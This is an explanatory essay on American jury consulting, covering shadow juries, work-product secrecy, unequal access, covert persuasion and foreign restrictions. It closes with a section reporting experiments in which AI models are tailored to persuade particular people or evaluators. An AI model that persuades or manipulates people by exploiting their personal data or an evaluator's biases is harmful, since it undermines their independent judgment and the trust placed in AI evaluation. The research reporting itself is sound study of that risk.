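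No general rule seems to require lawyers to disclose a shadow jury. Cunningham routinely tells the judge and the bailiff, and the consultants in The Jury Expert recommend telling the opponent as well. They also suggest asking the judge to forbid any mention of the shadow jury in front of the real one. Without such notice, the other side has to guess whether any of the spectators are shadow jurors. A reader of Schwartz's article recalled driving their mother to jury duty in Marshall, Texas, and staying to watch the trial, a suit against Microsoft. Afterwards a lawyer in the case admitted that he had taken the reader for a shadow juror hired by the defense.

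## Secrecy and unequal access to jury research

Shadow jurors sit in the courtroom, where a lawyer who suspects the other side has hired them can look for them. But mock trials, surveys and witness coaching take place in private, and the law lets lawyers keep nearly everything about them secret. Clients who can afford jury research therefore also control who learns the results.

Consultants take their own precautions against leaks. In *Keeping Secrets* (2009), Kacy Miller advises colleagues to print "confidential attorney work product" on every page, collect the mock jurors' notes, and check the trash cans before leaving the hotel. Miller also suggests telling mock jurors that all the parties are working together toward a settlement, although normally only one side knows about the exercise. Mock jurors who knew which side was paying might contact the other side afterwards.

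Such precautions would not help if a judge could order the consultant to hand over the results, so lawyers rely on the work product rule to prevent that.

### The tugboat case

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A tugboat had sunk, killing five of its nine crew. The owners' lawyer interviewed the survivors and obtained signed statements. A lawyer suing for one of the dead men demanded copies, along with a written account of anything witnesses had said aloud. The Court refused, reasoning that if opponents could see a lawyer's preparation on demand, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten."

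Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion in *Hickman v. Taylor*, also objected to free-riding. The plaintiff's lawyer had admitted that he wanted the material to make sure he overlooked nothing. Jackson replied that discovery, the stage at which each side can demand information from the other, was not meant to let lawyers work "on wits borrowed from the adversary."

The federal rules of civil procedure now include this protection and extend it to documents that a party's consultant prepares. They create two tiers:

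- **Ordinary work product**, such as a witness's signed statement. A judge can order a party to produce it if the opponent has a substantial need for it and could not get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.
- **Opinion work product**, meaning the impressions, conclusions and legal theories of a lawyer or other representative. Courts order its release only in rare and exceptional circumstances.

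A mock trial produces both ordinary and opinion work product. The jurors' raw answers look like ordinary work product, while the consultant's advice on which theme to use is opinion. Even the answers would be hard for an opponent to get. According to *The Work-Product Doctrine*, a chapter from a legal handbook, a party that can collect the same information itself probably can't show substantial need, and an opponent can usually hold its own mock trial. McGuireWoods suggests that having to interview 500 witnesses might count as undue hardship, but the rule does not specify whether being unable to afford a survey would.

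### Phil McGraw and the auditor

The leading decision on consultants is the Third Circuit's *In re Cendant Corporation Securities Litigation* (2003). Investors had sued the Cendant Corporation and its auditor, Ernst & Young, over alleged accounting fraud. After the investors settled, the two companies kept litigating against each other. Cendant's lawyers asked Simon Wood, a former Ernst & Young manager who had worked on the audits, about his meetings with Phil McGraw of Courtroom Sciences. McGraw, known on television as Dr. Phil, had helped Ernst & Young's lawyers prepare Wood to testify.

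Ernst & Young objected to the questions. A special master, appointed by the court to handle such disputes, allowed Cendant to ask only about the basic facts of the meetings. The trial judge overruled him and held that nothing about the meetings was protected. In the judge's view, a jury consultant advises witnesses to "spruce up" and tells them how to come across to a jury, and this advice is "the cosmetic applied," not legal advice. The appeals court reversed that decision and mostly restored the special master's ruling.

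| What Cendant wanted to ask Wood | Special master | Trial judge | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether he met McGraw, when, for how long, who was there and why | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether he practiced his testimony | No | Yes | Yes, within limits |
| What McGraw told him | No | Yes | No |
| Whether anyone took notes, recorded the sessions or gave him documents | No | Yes | No |

The appeals court pointed out that the judge had relied on a case about attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work product is a separate and broader protection, so it did not matter whether McGraw's help counted as legal advice. Ernst & Young's lawyers had also told McGraw their theories of the case and given him documents that reflected their thinking. Disclosing his advice could therefore reveal that thinking, and Cendant had shown no exceptional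 circumstances to justify it.

The trial judge had weakened his own argument by conceding that anyone would consider the advice protected if a lawyer had told Wood to shave or how to phrase an answer. It is hard to see why the same advice should lose protection when a consultant gives it with the lawyer present.

### Later decisions

*Cendant* binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Few other courts have published decisions on the question, according to an article on witness preparation in *The Jury Expert*. A federal court in California followed *Cendant* in *Hynix v. Rambus*. The court let lawyers ask whether a witness had met a consultant and rehearsed, but barred questions about advice on the witness's appearance or credibility.

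Courts have limited the protection in other cases. If a consultant also testifies as an expert, it covers only material that belongs solely to the consulting role. In a 2002 New York case, a lawyer who had summarized the complaint for witnesses had to hand over the summary because it contained nothing new. Consultants therefore have reason to be careful with generic tip sheets. Courts have not settled whether a consultant's advice stays secret if no lawyer is present.

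The protection can be broad in other ways. McGuireWoods' *Lawyers’ Selection of Intrinsically Unprotected Material Can Deserve Work Product Protection* describes a December 2025 ruling in which a Delaware court reasoned that even identifying which protected documents a party sent to an expert may reveal the party's strategy.

### What jurors could learn about a coached witness

Cendant argued that jurors were entitled to know what a consultant had told a witness, just as they may learn about other influences on testimony. The court answered with a narrow exception, under which even opinion work product may lose its protection when someone alleges that testimony was falsified. Cendant had conceded that it was not alleging this. An opponent would often find it difficult to make that allegation, because the best evidence would be what happened in the secret sessions.

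The exception also doesn't cover an honest witness whose memory has changed. In *Do Trial Consultants Spell the End of Justice* (2015), law professor Adam Benforado notes that the guidelines of the American Society of Trial Consultants allow repeated mock examinations and efforts to increase a witness's confidence. He argues that memory is easy to alter, so these practices could change what witnesses recall and how sure they feel, even if nobody tells them to lie. Jurors who mistake rehearsed confidence for a clear memory would give the testimony too much weight.

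The Jury Expert's article replies that lawyers normally attend these sessions and are responsible for the consultant's conduct. Research for the article, which was written for consultants and the lawyers who hire them, found no horror stories. That is limited reassurance, because *Cendant* keeps most of what happens in the sessions private.

Consultants have learned to weaken the question of whether a witness rehearsed. Letting lawyers ask it seems a reasonable compromise because it warns jurors without exposing the lawyers' strategy. But the same article recommends telling witnesses that a session is meant to review their testimony and prepare them for trial, not to practice or rehearse. It also suggests introducing the consultant by first name only, as part of the trial team. A witness could then sincerely deny having rehearsed, even after a long mock cross-examination.

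Jurors sometimes learn that a witness has had help from a consultant. In a securities fraud trial involving the media company Vivendi, a witness questioned by the opposing lawyer pointed out his jury consultant at the back of the courtroom. Lawyers dread this, perhaps more than they need to. TrialGraphix, a consulting firm, asked more than 4,000 people eligible for jury service how they would react on learning that a communication expert had prepared a witness. About 60 percent said it would make no difference, and the rest split about evenly between finding the witness more credible and less credible. The question was abstract, but the answers give little support to the idea that jurors would unfairly punish a witness for having had help.

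Secrecy is easier to justify for the advice itself, at least when it reflects the lawyers' theory of the case, than for facts. Kathleen Waits, in *Work Product Protection for Witness Statements* (1985), argues for ending the protection that *Hickman* gave to recorded statements. Waits thinks competition between lawyers helps in interpreting evidence but wastes money in collecting it, because each side has to pay for the same interviews. The rule also favors large institutions. Lawyers would still have strong reasons to take statements if opponents could read them.

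Waits limits the argument to witness statements. It would apply partly to community surveys, which also collect facts, but the point about incentives is less convincing there. A lawyer can hardly prepare for trial without talking to the witnesses, but a survey is optional, and a client might well decline to pay for one that the opponent would get for free.

### Judges who want to know about mock trials

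Parties usually don't tell the court about a mock trial, but a few federal judges in eastern Texas require them to. In the Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order RC-47* (2010), Judge Ron Clark required parties to notify the court privately, without informing the opponent, and to include a brief description of the method and the expected number of participants. He wanted to know whether to summon a larger jury panel, since people who had taken part in a mock trial might be unfit to serve.

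Two other judges, Rodney Gilstrap and Roy Payne, went further in the Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order Regarding Mock Juries*, which they signed in 2011 and 2012. The order strongly discourages mock trials with residents of the division where the case is pending. A party that has held one must notify the court and the other side in writing, check the jury list for anyone who took part, and give the judge the names of all participants.

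None of this reveals which arguments the party tested or how the mock jurors voted. The orders protect the supply of unbiased jurors but do not reduce the advantage a party gains from its research.

### What research costs and who pays for it

Published figures on fees are scattered and old. In 2004 a partner at the law firm Proskauer Rose estimated $30,000 for focus groups, $60,000 for a mock trial, and $100,000 for a shadow jury. Prices vary with the size of the project. Sums like these would use up much of the value of an ordinary injury claim but are trivial in a billion-dollar patent suit. Big companies and large plaintiffs' firms can spread the cost over many cases, which most people who sue or face charges can't do.

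In a reply to Benforado, Diane Wiley, a jury consultant since 1973, accepts that unequal access to jury research is unfair but considers it a small part of a larger problem. Richer clients have always been able to buy more lawyers, investigators and expert witnesses. Many consultants offer free work or charge according to a client's income, but Wiley writes that every public defender's office she knows of has too few lawyers and too little money for experts.

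Prosecutors can use official records that defense lawyers can't search. The Arizona prosecutors who checked jurors in a confidential FBI database did not need a consultant to gain an advantage. In such cases the public pays for the prosecution's research on jurors but not for the defense's.

### When courts pay for a consultant

Poor defendants who want public money for a consultant usually rely on *Ake v. Oklahoma*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. Glen Ake faced two murder charges, and his only defense was insanity. The trial court refused to pay for a psychiatrist, and no one at the trial could testify about his sanity at the time of the killings (Groendyke, "Ake v. Oklahoma," 2007). The Supreme Court held that the state must provide a psychiatrist when a defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant issue. Courts have since extended the principle to other experts, but defendants must show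 that they need one.

Requests for jury consultants nearly always fail that test. *United States v. Rivera* cites several refusals. One court reasoned that any competent lawyer can pick a fair jury, and that the state need not match the extra help a rich defendant can buy. Another wrote that a jury selection expert is "no more necessary than a tout at the race track" (a tout sells betting tips). North Carolina's highest court upheld a refusal in 1983, according to the UNC School of Government's *Experts/Resources for Indigent Defendants*.

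Another objection to publicly funded jury consultants is that money for defending the poor is scarce. When Neil Entwistle stood trial in Massachusetts for murdering his wife and baby daughter, the judge refused to fund a consultant. *The Indigent Defendant's Right to a Jury Consultant* (2008), a post on the criminal defense blog Simple Justice, supported the judge's decision, arguing that every dollar would come from the budget for thousands of other poor defendants.

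The exceptions are mostly notorious or capital cases. In 1993 a Los Angeles judge appointed Jo-Ellan Dimitrius, who later advised O. J. Simpson's defense, to help two men accused of trying to kill the truck driver Reginald Denny during the 1992 riots. Nidal Hasan, the army officer tried for the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, asked for a consultant who would cost $40,000. The military judge granted the appointment in an order included in the ABA's *Motion to Compel Appointment of Expert Assistance in Member Selection* (2018). The amounts can be small. The Federal Judicial Center's *Ex Parte, Sealed Order Granting Motion for Funds*, a sample order for a death penalty case, provides $3,500, about 6 percent of Proskauer's price for a mock trial.

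In refusing these requests from poor defendants, courts have dismissed consultants' work as guesswork, yet *Cendant* protected a consultant's advice to a paying company as part of the core of trial strategy. The rulings do not strictly conflict, because work-product protection covers bad advice as well as good, while *Ake* covers only what a fair trial requires. Judges can also reasonably decline to pay for help with jury selection, since the evidence that consultants improve it is weak. That is a poorer reason for refusing to fund a small focus group, which could show an overworked public defender which parts of the case confuse people.

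### Proposals to share the research

Some critics want each side to hand over its survey data. Herbsleb and colleagues argued in 1979 that survey results are facts, so the protection for lawyers' opinions should not cover them. Sahler proposed an ethics rule in 1996 that would give the data to both sides before jury selection. Gold had gone further in 1987, suggesting that judges be able to demand a memorandum describing the consultant's advice and how the lawyers planned to use it. Gold's proposal would expose the kind of thinking that *Hickman* protects, but the other two would reveal much less.

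Jackson's objection applies to all of them. Suppose a $60,000 survey would raise one side's chance of winning a $5 million suit by three percentage points. That advantage is worth $150,000 on average, so the client should buy the survey. If the opponent also gets the results and the benefits cancel out, the client has spent $60,000 for nothing. Each side would then wait for the other to pay, and probably neither would.

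The loss might not matter much when a survey only helps one side beat the other. Surveys can also show that a community is too hostile for a fair trial, as one did before Joan Little's trial, and defendants would still have a reason to pay for that. A shared forecast might even help the parties settle, if the sample was large enough to trust.

New Jersey already requires limited sharing of juror research, covering searches of government databases. Free-riding is a minor concern for these searches because they cost little and the opponent cannot run them independently.

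Benforado proposes that consultants stop working for individual parties and instead join a court-run "trial integrity unit" that would choose juries and check evidence for psychological bias. He doubts that publicly funded consultants for poor defendants would be enough, since the rich would still hire the best ones and prosecutors would soon want their own. Wiley replies that no such unit could know a case as well as the lawyers do. Jason Barnes and Brian Patterson, who design courtroom graphics, think the judge already has this job and needs better training for it.

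A court could also appoint a neutral expert to survey the community and give both sides the results. Neither side would be using the other's research, but the survey could not test either side's arguments without revealing them. It would cost less to give the actual panel detailed written questionnaires and share the answers with both sides, as in Judge Orrick's court. A wealthy party could still pay a consultant to analyze the answers and compare them with a private survey.

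## Why American law permits these techniques and other systems forbid some

Judges have explained why lawyers may keep their jury research secret, but they have said much less about why lawyers may use it to persuade. As written, the ethics rules forbid much of this persuasion. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.4(e), a lawyer at trial may not "allude to any matter that the lawyer does not reasonably believe is relevant" or that admissible evidence will not support. The rule also bars lawyers from claiming personal knowledge of disputed facts or giving their own opinion of who should win. Every state has a similar rule.

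### Rules that regulators ignore

Ciolino, a law professor in New Orleans, argues that these rules prohibit much of what law schools teach. Students in trial courses learn to seem trustworthy, stir jurors' emotions and tell a story with heroes and villains, none of which is evidence. According to a famous story, Clarence Darrow went further and put a wire in his cigar so that the ash grew without falling, and jurors watched the ash instead of listening to his opponent.

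Yet Ciolino found no reported American decision that disciplined a lawyer for using the standard techniques. Courts have occasionally disciplined lawyers for open appeals to emotion or for stating personal opinions, but only in extreme cases.

Regulators could leave things as they are. The legal ethics scholar Geoffrey Hazard read the rule as a reminder that arguing a case differs from testifying in it, and he trusted disciplinary officials to decide when a lawyer had gone too far. Ciolino objects that the rule of law requires officials to apply the rules they announce. Regulators could start enforcing the rule strictly, but many techniques work only because nobody notices them, and lawyers have used some for over two thousand years. Or regulators could openly permit appeals to irrelevant matters, which would mean giving up the ideal that courts decide on the evidence.

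Ciolino would rather forbid only "unreasonable" persuasion. A court would ask how long lawyers have used a technique, how common it is, and how the lawyer in the case used it. It would consider whether the technique was open or covert, what harm it was likely to do, and whether the other side used it first. Ciolino also gives weight to whether all parties could use the technique and whether an opponent could counter it.

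Vivid storytelling would pass this test. Before the jury toured O. J. Simpson's house, according to several accounts, his defense team replaced photographs of white people with photographs of black people. (His lead lawyer, Johnnie Cochran, later denied any part in it.) This would fail the test, because prosecutors had no similar opportunity and no easy way to respond. The Reptile method could pass or fail, because it may be manipulative but is also common, and opposing lawyers can respond to it.

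A flexible standard can also change with the profession. In the 1920s, a lawyer defending a man accused of poisoning his wife drank the alleged poison during his closing argument, which few lawyers would call reasonable today. Doctors pumped the lawyer's stomach during the next recess, and the jury acquitted his client.

The proposal's weakness is that it relies on custom, so a misleading technique would become easier to defend as more lawyers paid consultants to teach it. The present rule already refers to what a lawyer "reasonably" believes is relevant, so regulators' reluctance to act may matter more than the wording.

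Courts are ambivalent about emotion. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), a man charged with having a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit the earlier conviction so that the jury would not hear the details. The Supreme Court sided with him, but added that prosecutors may generally present evidence to show a fact's "human significance" as well as to prove it. Lawyers who tell juries moving stories can find support in that opinion.

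### Influence that jurors cannot notice

Ciolino treats secrecy as one factor among several, but another law professor, Victor Gold, considered it the main problem. In *Covert Advocacy*, Gold (1987) argued that psychological techniques threaten the legitimacy of juries when they influence jurors subconsciously. Jurors who don't notice an influence can't reject it the way they could reject a bad argument.

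His best example, described in a shorter version of the article, comes from experiments on how witnesses speak. "Powerless" speakers hedge, use fillers such as "you know," and end statements as if they were questions. Mock jurors found powerful speakers more credible and awarded more money to plaintiffs whose witnesses spoke powerfully. But powerless speech was a sign of low social status, not of dishonesty. Few jurors would agree to trust a witness less for being poor, yet many did something close to that without realizing it, even when the judge's instructions warned them against it.

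In another of Gold's examples, a lawyer can plant an idea through the wording of a question, and jurors may hold on to it even if the witness's answer contradicts it. In another, a consultant suggested filling the courtroom with spectators to distract jurors from the other side's evidence. Gold also objects to combining jury selection with tailored argument. A lawyer tells the panel that the aim is an impartial jury, tries to seat people with useful biases, and then presents the case in a way that triggers those biases.

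Tanford and Tanford replied directly to Gold a year later in *Better Trials Through Science* (1988), arguing that Gold misunderstood how juries behave and exaggerated the harm. In their view, jurors arrive with biases whether or not a psychologist is involved, and a psychologist can help a lawyer find and correct them. They therefore thought working with psychologists made verdicts more rational and saw no reason to restrict it.

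Gold's own example partly supports the Tanfords. If jurors wrongly distrust a poor witness who hedges, a consultant who teaches that witness to speak plainly corrects an error. But the same research would help a lawyer fluster an honest opposing witness into hedging. Consultants are paid to win, so they have reason to correct only the biases that hurt their client. The Tanfords' argument works best when both sides have equally good consultants.

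Benforado is less optimistic about psychologists in this role. He wants courts to apply research findings on eyewitnesses, interrogation and judges' biases, and he finds it ironic that trial consulting, a field full of scientists, hinders such reform.

Gold relied less on bans than on making jurors harder to manipulate. He wanted to give them a more active part in the trial, tell them early what they needed to know to resist covert techniques, and improve the conditions of jury service to attract better-educated people. These remedies don't require a judge to detect the manipulation, which he thought judges could seldom do.

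### Where the reasons for tolerance come from

No American court appears to have set out a full justification for jury consulting. Judges have given some reasons while deciding narrower questions, and scholars have supplied the rest.

| Reason for tolerance | Who has given it |
|---|---|
| Both sides may use the techniques | The Supreme Court, about strikes; scholars, about consulting |
| An opponent or the judge can answer them | Courts, about trial argument in general |
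| Their effects look small | Scholars; courts mainly when refusing to pay for a consultant |
| No workable line separates a consultant from a shrewd colleague | Scholars; courts make a similar point about the limits of argument |
| Jurors deliberate as a group and then disband | Scholars, mostly by inference from how juries work |
| Named lawyers answer for misconduct | Judges and bar associations |

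### Equal sides and open argument

In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Supreme Court described peremptory strikes as a way to remove extreme jurors on both sides. The psychologist Michael Saks extended this reasoning to consultants in 1987. He thought that if both sides had scientific help, they would come closer to an impartial jury than had ever been possible. He acknowledged the critics' reply that both sides seldom have such help in American courts.

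A trial in which both sides have consultants can be evenly matched and still produce an inaccurate verdict. Suppose each side hires a consultant to make its witnesses sound confident. Neither gains an advantage, but jurors can no longer learn much from a witness's confidence. If hesitation had been a useful sign of a shaky memory, the jury is now worse at judging testimony.

The argument that opponents and judges can respond is stronger for what lawyers say aloud. A lawyer who builds a closing argument around a theme from a mock trial has to present it in open court, where the opponent can attack it and the judge can tell jurors to disregard anything improper. The law presumes that jurors follow such instructions, and the Supreme Court relied on that presumption in *Richardson v. Marsh* (1987).

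Experiments on powerless speech are evidence against that presumption, and so is Salerno and colleagues' finding that a promise to be fair did not weaken the effect of jurors' attitudes. An opponent may also be able to answer an argument without knowing why the lawyer chose it. If a lawyer quotes one juror's favorite novel, as Judge Alsup feared in the Oracle case, the opponent can call the comparison misleading but can't warn that juror about the flattery.

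### Small effects and group decisions

Some scholars defend consultants by arguing that they make little difference. Research on jury selection gives this view some support, but it is an awkward defense for an industry that advertises its power to win cases. It is also weaker for mock juries and shadow juries, whose effects could be large, since nobody has measured them well. And anyone who tolerates these techniques only because their effects are small would have to stop if the techniques improved.

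Deliberation offers some protection against persuasion aimed at an individual juror. An argument that wins over one juror by drawing on her favorite book may sound weak when she repeats it to eleven people who have not read the book. Juries also need broad agreement, so a lawyer usually gains little by persuading only one juror, unless a single holdout can prevent a verdict.

That protection largely disappears when a technique affects every juror. Kalven and Zeisel also found that about nine in ten juries reached the verdict that most members had favored on the first ballot. If each of twelve jurors independently has a 50 percent chance of favoring the plaintiff at the start, the probability that at least seven do is 39 percent.

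| What the persuasion achieves | Chance that at least seven of twelve start out favoring the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| Raises one juror's chance from 50% to 70% | 43% |
| Raises every juror's chance from 50% to 55% | 53% |

Persuading every juror slightly helps a lawyer much more than persuading one juror strongly. Deliberation therefore protects better against flattery aimed at one juror than against a theme tested on mock juries.

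A jury's short life also limits persuasion. American Heritage, a history magazine, describes a jury as a nearly anonymous body that gathers from the public, delivers a verdict and goes back to ordinary life. A consultant therefore can't try one approach on a jury and later try an improved one on the same people. But a firm that handles many similar cases can still learn what works on juries in general.

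### Consultants, colleagues and responsibility

In 1995 James Philip, the president of the Illinois Senate, proposed banning trial consulting by nonlawyers. His spokesman said consultants existed to "stack the deck." But lawyers have always asked partners, spouses and friends what they think of a juror or an argument. A ban on paid advice from psychologists would leave the same advice legal when it came from a colleague who had read the psychologists' books. Critics could also ask why the state should ban consultants but allow investigators and expert witnesses.

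One important difference between expert witnesses and trial consultants is that the other side knows who the experts are and can cross-examine them. Still, it is hard to define trial consulting without including ordinary legal advice. Courts have had similar trouble defining improper argument. In *State v. Gibson*, a 2011 Connecticut case quoted by Ciolino, the court reasoned that no exact rule could set the limits of fair comment and that "something must be allowed for the zeal of counsel in the heat of argument."

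This is a good argument against banning a profession, but a much weaker one against restricting particular techniques. A law can abolish peremptory strikes, limit questions or forbid certain uses of personal data without defining who counts as a consultant. American courts already forbid race-based strikes and questions that commit a juror to a result.

The last reason is that an identifiable lawyer is responsible for a consultant's work. Consultants need no license, but the lawyers who hire them do, and ethics rules require lawyers to supervise the people who assist them. Judge Orrick relied on this responsibility when he fined Alston & Bird for an investigator's LinkedIn searches.

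He could do so because his order was specific and the searches left a trace. Professional responsibility is a weaker safeguard where regulators do not enforce the rule, as Ciolino found with most persuasion techniques, or where people outside the client's team cannot learn what happened. Work-product protection keeps much of the evidence private. A lawyer's license is therefore a useful safeguard against forbidden contact with jurors but does little to discourage covert persuasion.

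### Damage to trust

Abramson (2000), in *We, The Jury*, argues that consultants may do harm even if they have almost no effect on verdicts, because public confidence in juries falls when people believe that experts can manipulate them. A losing party who thinks the other side won by paying for consultants has less reason to accept the verdict.

Justice Stephen Breyer raised a similar concern in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), a case about racially motivated strikes. He suggested that the "scientific" use of strikes might add to "public cynicism about the fairness of the jury system," and he called for reconsidering peremptory challenges altogether. No other justice joined his opinion, so it did not change the law.

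Direct evidence on this point is thin. For *Perceived Fairness of the Psychologist Trial Consultant* (1996), Stolle, Robbennolt and Wiener asked 132 undergraduates at Saint Louis University to read case summaries and rate the fairness of the procedure on 21 items. The results suggested that a consultant on either side might not affect perceived fairness. Some later accounts emphasize that people thought a trial fairer when both sides or neither had a consultant.

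Katz (2011) tested that idea in a follow-up, *The impact of trial consultants on perceptions of procedural justice*, which randomly assigned 255 people eligible for jury service to versions of a criminal case with stronger or weaker evidence and with consultants on one side or both. Katz found weak to moderate support for the prediction that people would see a trial with consultants on both sides as fairer. The strength of the evidence affected how likely participants were to convict, but the balance of consultants did not significantly change that effect.

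These studies weaken the claim that people are outraged as soon as they learn of a consultant. They do not refute Abramson, who was concerned with public confidence in juries over years of notorious trials. Their participants read that a psychologist had helped one side in an invented case, which is different from watching a celebrity go free and believing that a consultant picked the jury.

Abramson's argument also has the uncomfortable implication that secrecy does some good. If the harm comes from people believing that experts control juries, keeping most consulting out of sight reduces it. Disclosure would let people judge the practice for themselves, but it might also spread that belief.

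### England and Wales: almost no questions

England and Wales have gone furthest in removing the opportunities jury consultants depend on. Defendants could once strike seven jurors without giving a reason. Parliament cut the number to three in 1977 and abolished these strikes in the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Supporters of abolition complained that defendants tried together were combining their strikes to shape the jury.

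In England, either side can still challenge a juror for cause, but it normally needs a reason before anyone may question that juror. Judges ask prospective jurors whether they know the people in the case or could manage a long trial. They permit broader questioning only in exceptional cases, such as the 1995 fraud trial of Kevin Maxwell, son of the newspaper owner Robert Maxwell, which followed years of publicity. A court can usually swear in a jury in minutes, so a juror profile would be of little use.

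English courts rely instead on drawing jurors at random. In *R v Ford* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that a trial judge could not arrange a racially mixed jury, because fairness comes from random selection. This prevents lawyers from shaping the jury, but a juror with a strong undisclosed bias may serve because nobody asked about it.

The system is also not perfectly even, because prosecutors kept an old power to "stand by" a juror, which in practice removes the juror without a stated reason. Official guidelines limit the use of this power mainly to national security and terrorism cases and to jurors who are plainly unsuitable, such as someone unable to read the documents in a complex trial.

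England also restricts witness preparation. In *R v Momodou* (2005), the Court of Appeal ruled that nobody may coach witnesses for a criminal trial, though witnesses may learn about the courtroom and the order of events. The court feared that even well-meant training could change a witness's account. Barristers may not rehearse or coach witnesses in civil cases either. Much of the help that Phil McGraw's clients buy would therefore be improper in England.

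English barristers may still tell stories, appeal to emotion and try to seem trustworthy, and no general rule appears to forbid a private mock jury. There is little demand for one, partly because English judges decide nearly all civil cases, which are jury consultants' main source of income in the United States.

### Canada: strikes abolished after one acquittal

Canada allowed peremptory strikes until 2019. Each side had 20 in a first-degree murder case, 12 for other serious crimes and 4 for lesser ones. In February 2018 a Saskatchewan jury acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, of killing Colten Boushie, a 22-year-old Cree man. The defense had used its strikes to remove people who appeared to be Indigenous. The verdict caused protests across the country, and within weeks the government introduced a bill to abolish the strikes.

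Canada's law abolishing peremptory challenges took effect on September 19, 2019, the day Pardeep Singh Chouhan was due to choose a jury for his murder trial. He argued that the abolition violated his right to an impartial jury. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument in *R v Chouhan* (2021), with one of the nine judges dissenting on that question. The majority reasoned that defendants have a right to an impartial jury, but not to any particular method of choosing it. Random selection, challenges for cause and the judge's instructions remained as safeguards.

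Parliament also had judges, rather than two laypeople, decide challenges for cause, and allowed them to set a juror aside to maintain public confidence in the justice system. Lawyers can still ask about racial prejudice where there is a realistic risk of it, as the Supreme Court held in *R v Williams* (1998). But they usually have to use a short question that the judge has approved, with little or no follow-up. A Canadian lawyer can therefore look for a specific bias but has little chance to build rapport or introduce a theme.

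Canada also limits research by prosecutors. In *R v Yumnu* (2012), the Supreme Court allowed them to check police databases to see whether a criminal record disqualified a prospective juror, but required them to share relevant findings with the defense. This disclosure requirement addresses the unequal access at issue in Maricopa County without banning all research.

Arizona later abolished peremptory strikes too, so American states differ from one another on this as well as from other countries. Both Canada and Arizona acted mainly to reduce discrimination in jury selection. The change made consultants less useful in choosing juries, but neither place aimed to ban optimized persuasion.

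### France: a ban on profiling judges

France's best-known restriction protects judges instead of jurors. A 2016 law required courts to publish their decisions online free of charge, which would let companies analyze rulings in bulk. That year Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and programmer, used published decisions to compare judges who heard foreigners' appeals against deportation. Some judges rejected nearly all the appeals, while others were much more lenient.

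Parliament responded in Article 33 of a justice reform law of March 23, 2019. The article leaves judges' names in published decisions unless publication would endanger someone's safety or privacy. But it forbids anyone to reuse data identifying judges or court clerks if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict their professional behavior. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same as for the existing offense of unlawfully collecting personal data.

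The words "purpose or effect" make the ban broad. A company that ranks judges by how often they side with employers plainly breaks it, and a scholar who publishes the same figures to study bias may also break it. Researchers and companies can still analyze a whole court's decisions if they do not single out individual judges, though that may be hard in a small court.

France's Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, upheld the ban. It accepted Parliament's concern that profiles could be used to pressure judges or steer cases toward favorable courts. It also rejected the argument that the ban treated parties unfairly.

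Critics replied that judges exercise public power and that the public should be able to examine how they use it. The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen attacked the law in a 2019 article, *France Criminalises Research on Judges*. If the outcome of a deportation appeal depends heavily on which judge hears it, as Benesty's figures suggest, the person facing deportation has a strong interest in knowing that.

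The ban may also favor experienced lawyers. A large firm that appears before the same judges every month can learn their habits without a database, but a newcomer might have relied on published statistics. In the United States, companies openly sell figures on how individual judges rule.

There is a reasonable case for protecting judges more than jurors from profiling. A judge may hear similar cases for decades and leave hundreds of written decisions, so a judge's profile can be more accurate than a juror's. Lawyers can also reuse it in later cases, whereas a jury disbands after the verdict. But judges give written reasons that a higher court can review, and jurors in most American cases do not. Profiling can also help expose a judge's bias, even though it can help a lawyer exploit it.

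French law is less strict about jurors. In the criminal courts that still use them, the defense can remove up to four jurors at a first trial and the prosecution three. Neither side may explain its reasons, and the lawyers do not question jurors beforehand, so they choose whom to remove mostly by name, occupation and appearance.

The ban on profiling judges appears to remain in force, but there seem to be no reported prosecutions under it. So it is hard to tell how far courts would apply it to academic research, or whether the threat of prison has deterred companies and scholars from work that a court would have allowed.

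## What experiments show about AI persuasion of particular evaluators

France's ban on profiling judges rests partly on the belief that knowing the evaluator gives a litigant an advantage. Experiments with AI systems have begun to measure that advantage and to test whether a system needs to know who the evaluator is to persuade them.

An AI system can tailor its arguments to an evaluator by using personal data, much as a consultant uses a juror profile. It can also tailor them without a profile if its developer has trained it on what earlier evaluators approved of. Some evaluators are AI models, whose judgments can depend on the wording of the work they evaluate. Researchers have studied these three cases separately, mostly outside courtrooms.

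### Arguments fitted to personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on using personal data to persuade. The experiment randomly paired each of 900 people with either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, for a short online debate. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation. Before and after the debate, participants rated how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should wear uniforms.

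| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with a human who had no data |
|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −16% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% (significant) |

An 81 percent rise in the odds means that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in about 64 percent of the cases where their persuasiveness differed (1.81 ÷ 2.81).

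The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still a 49 percent gain in the odds, but with a margin of error from a 3 percent loss to a 128 percent gain. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not that the data helped.

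Much larger experiments suggest that personal data add little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Some models received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. Others were trained on data that also included nine demographic and political details.

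| Change to the model | Opinion shift without it, in points | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same selection, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |

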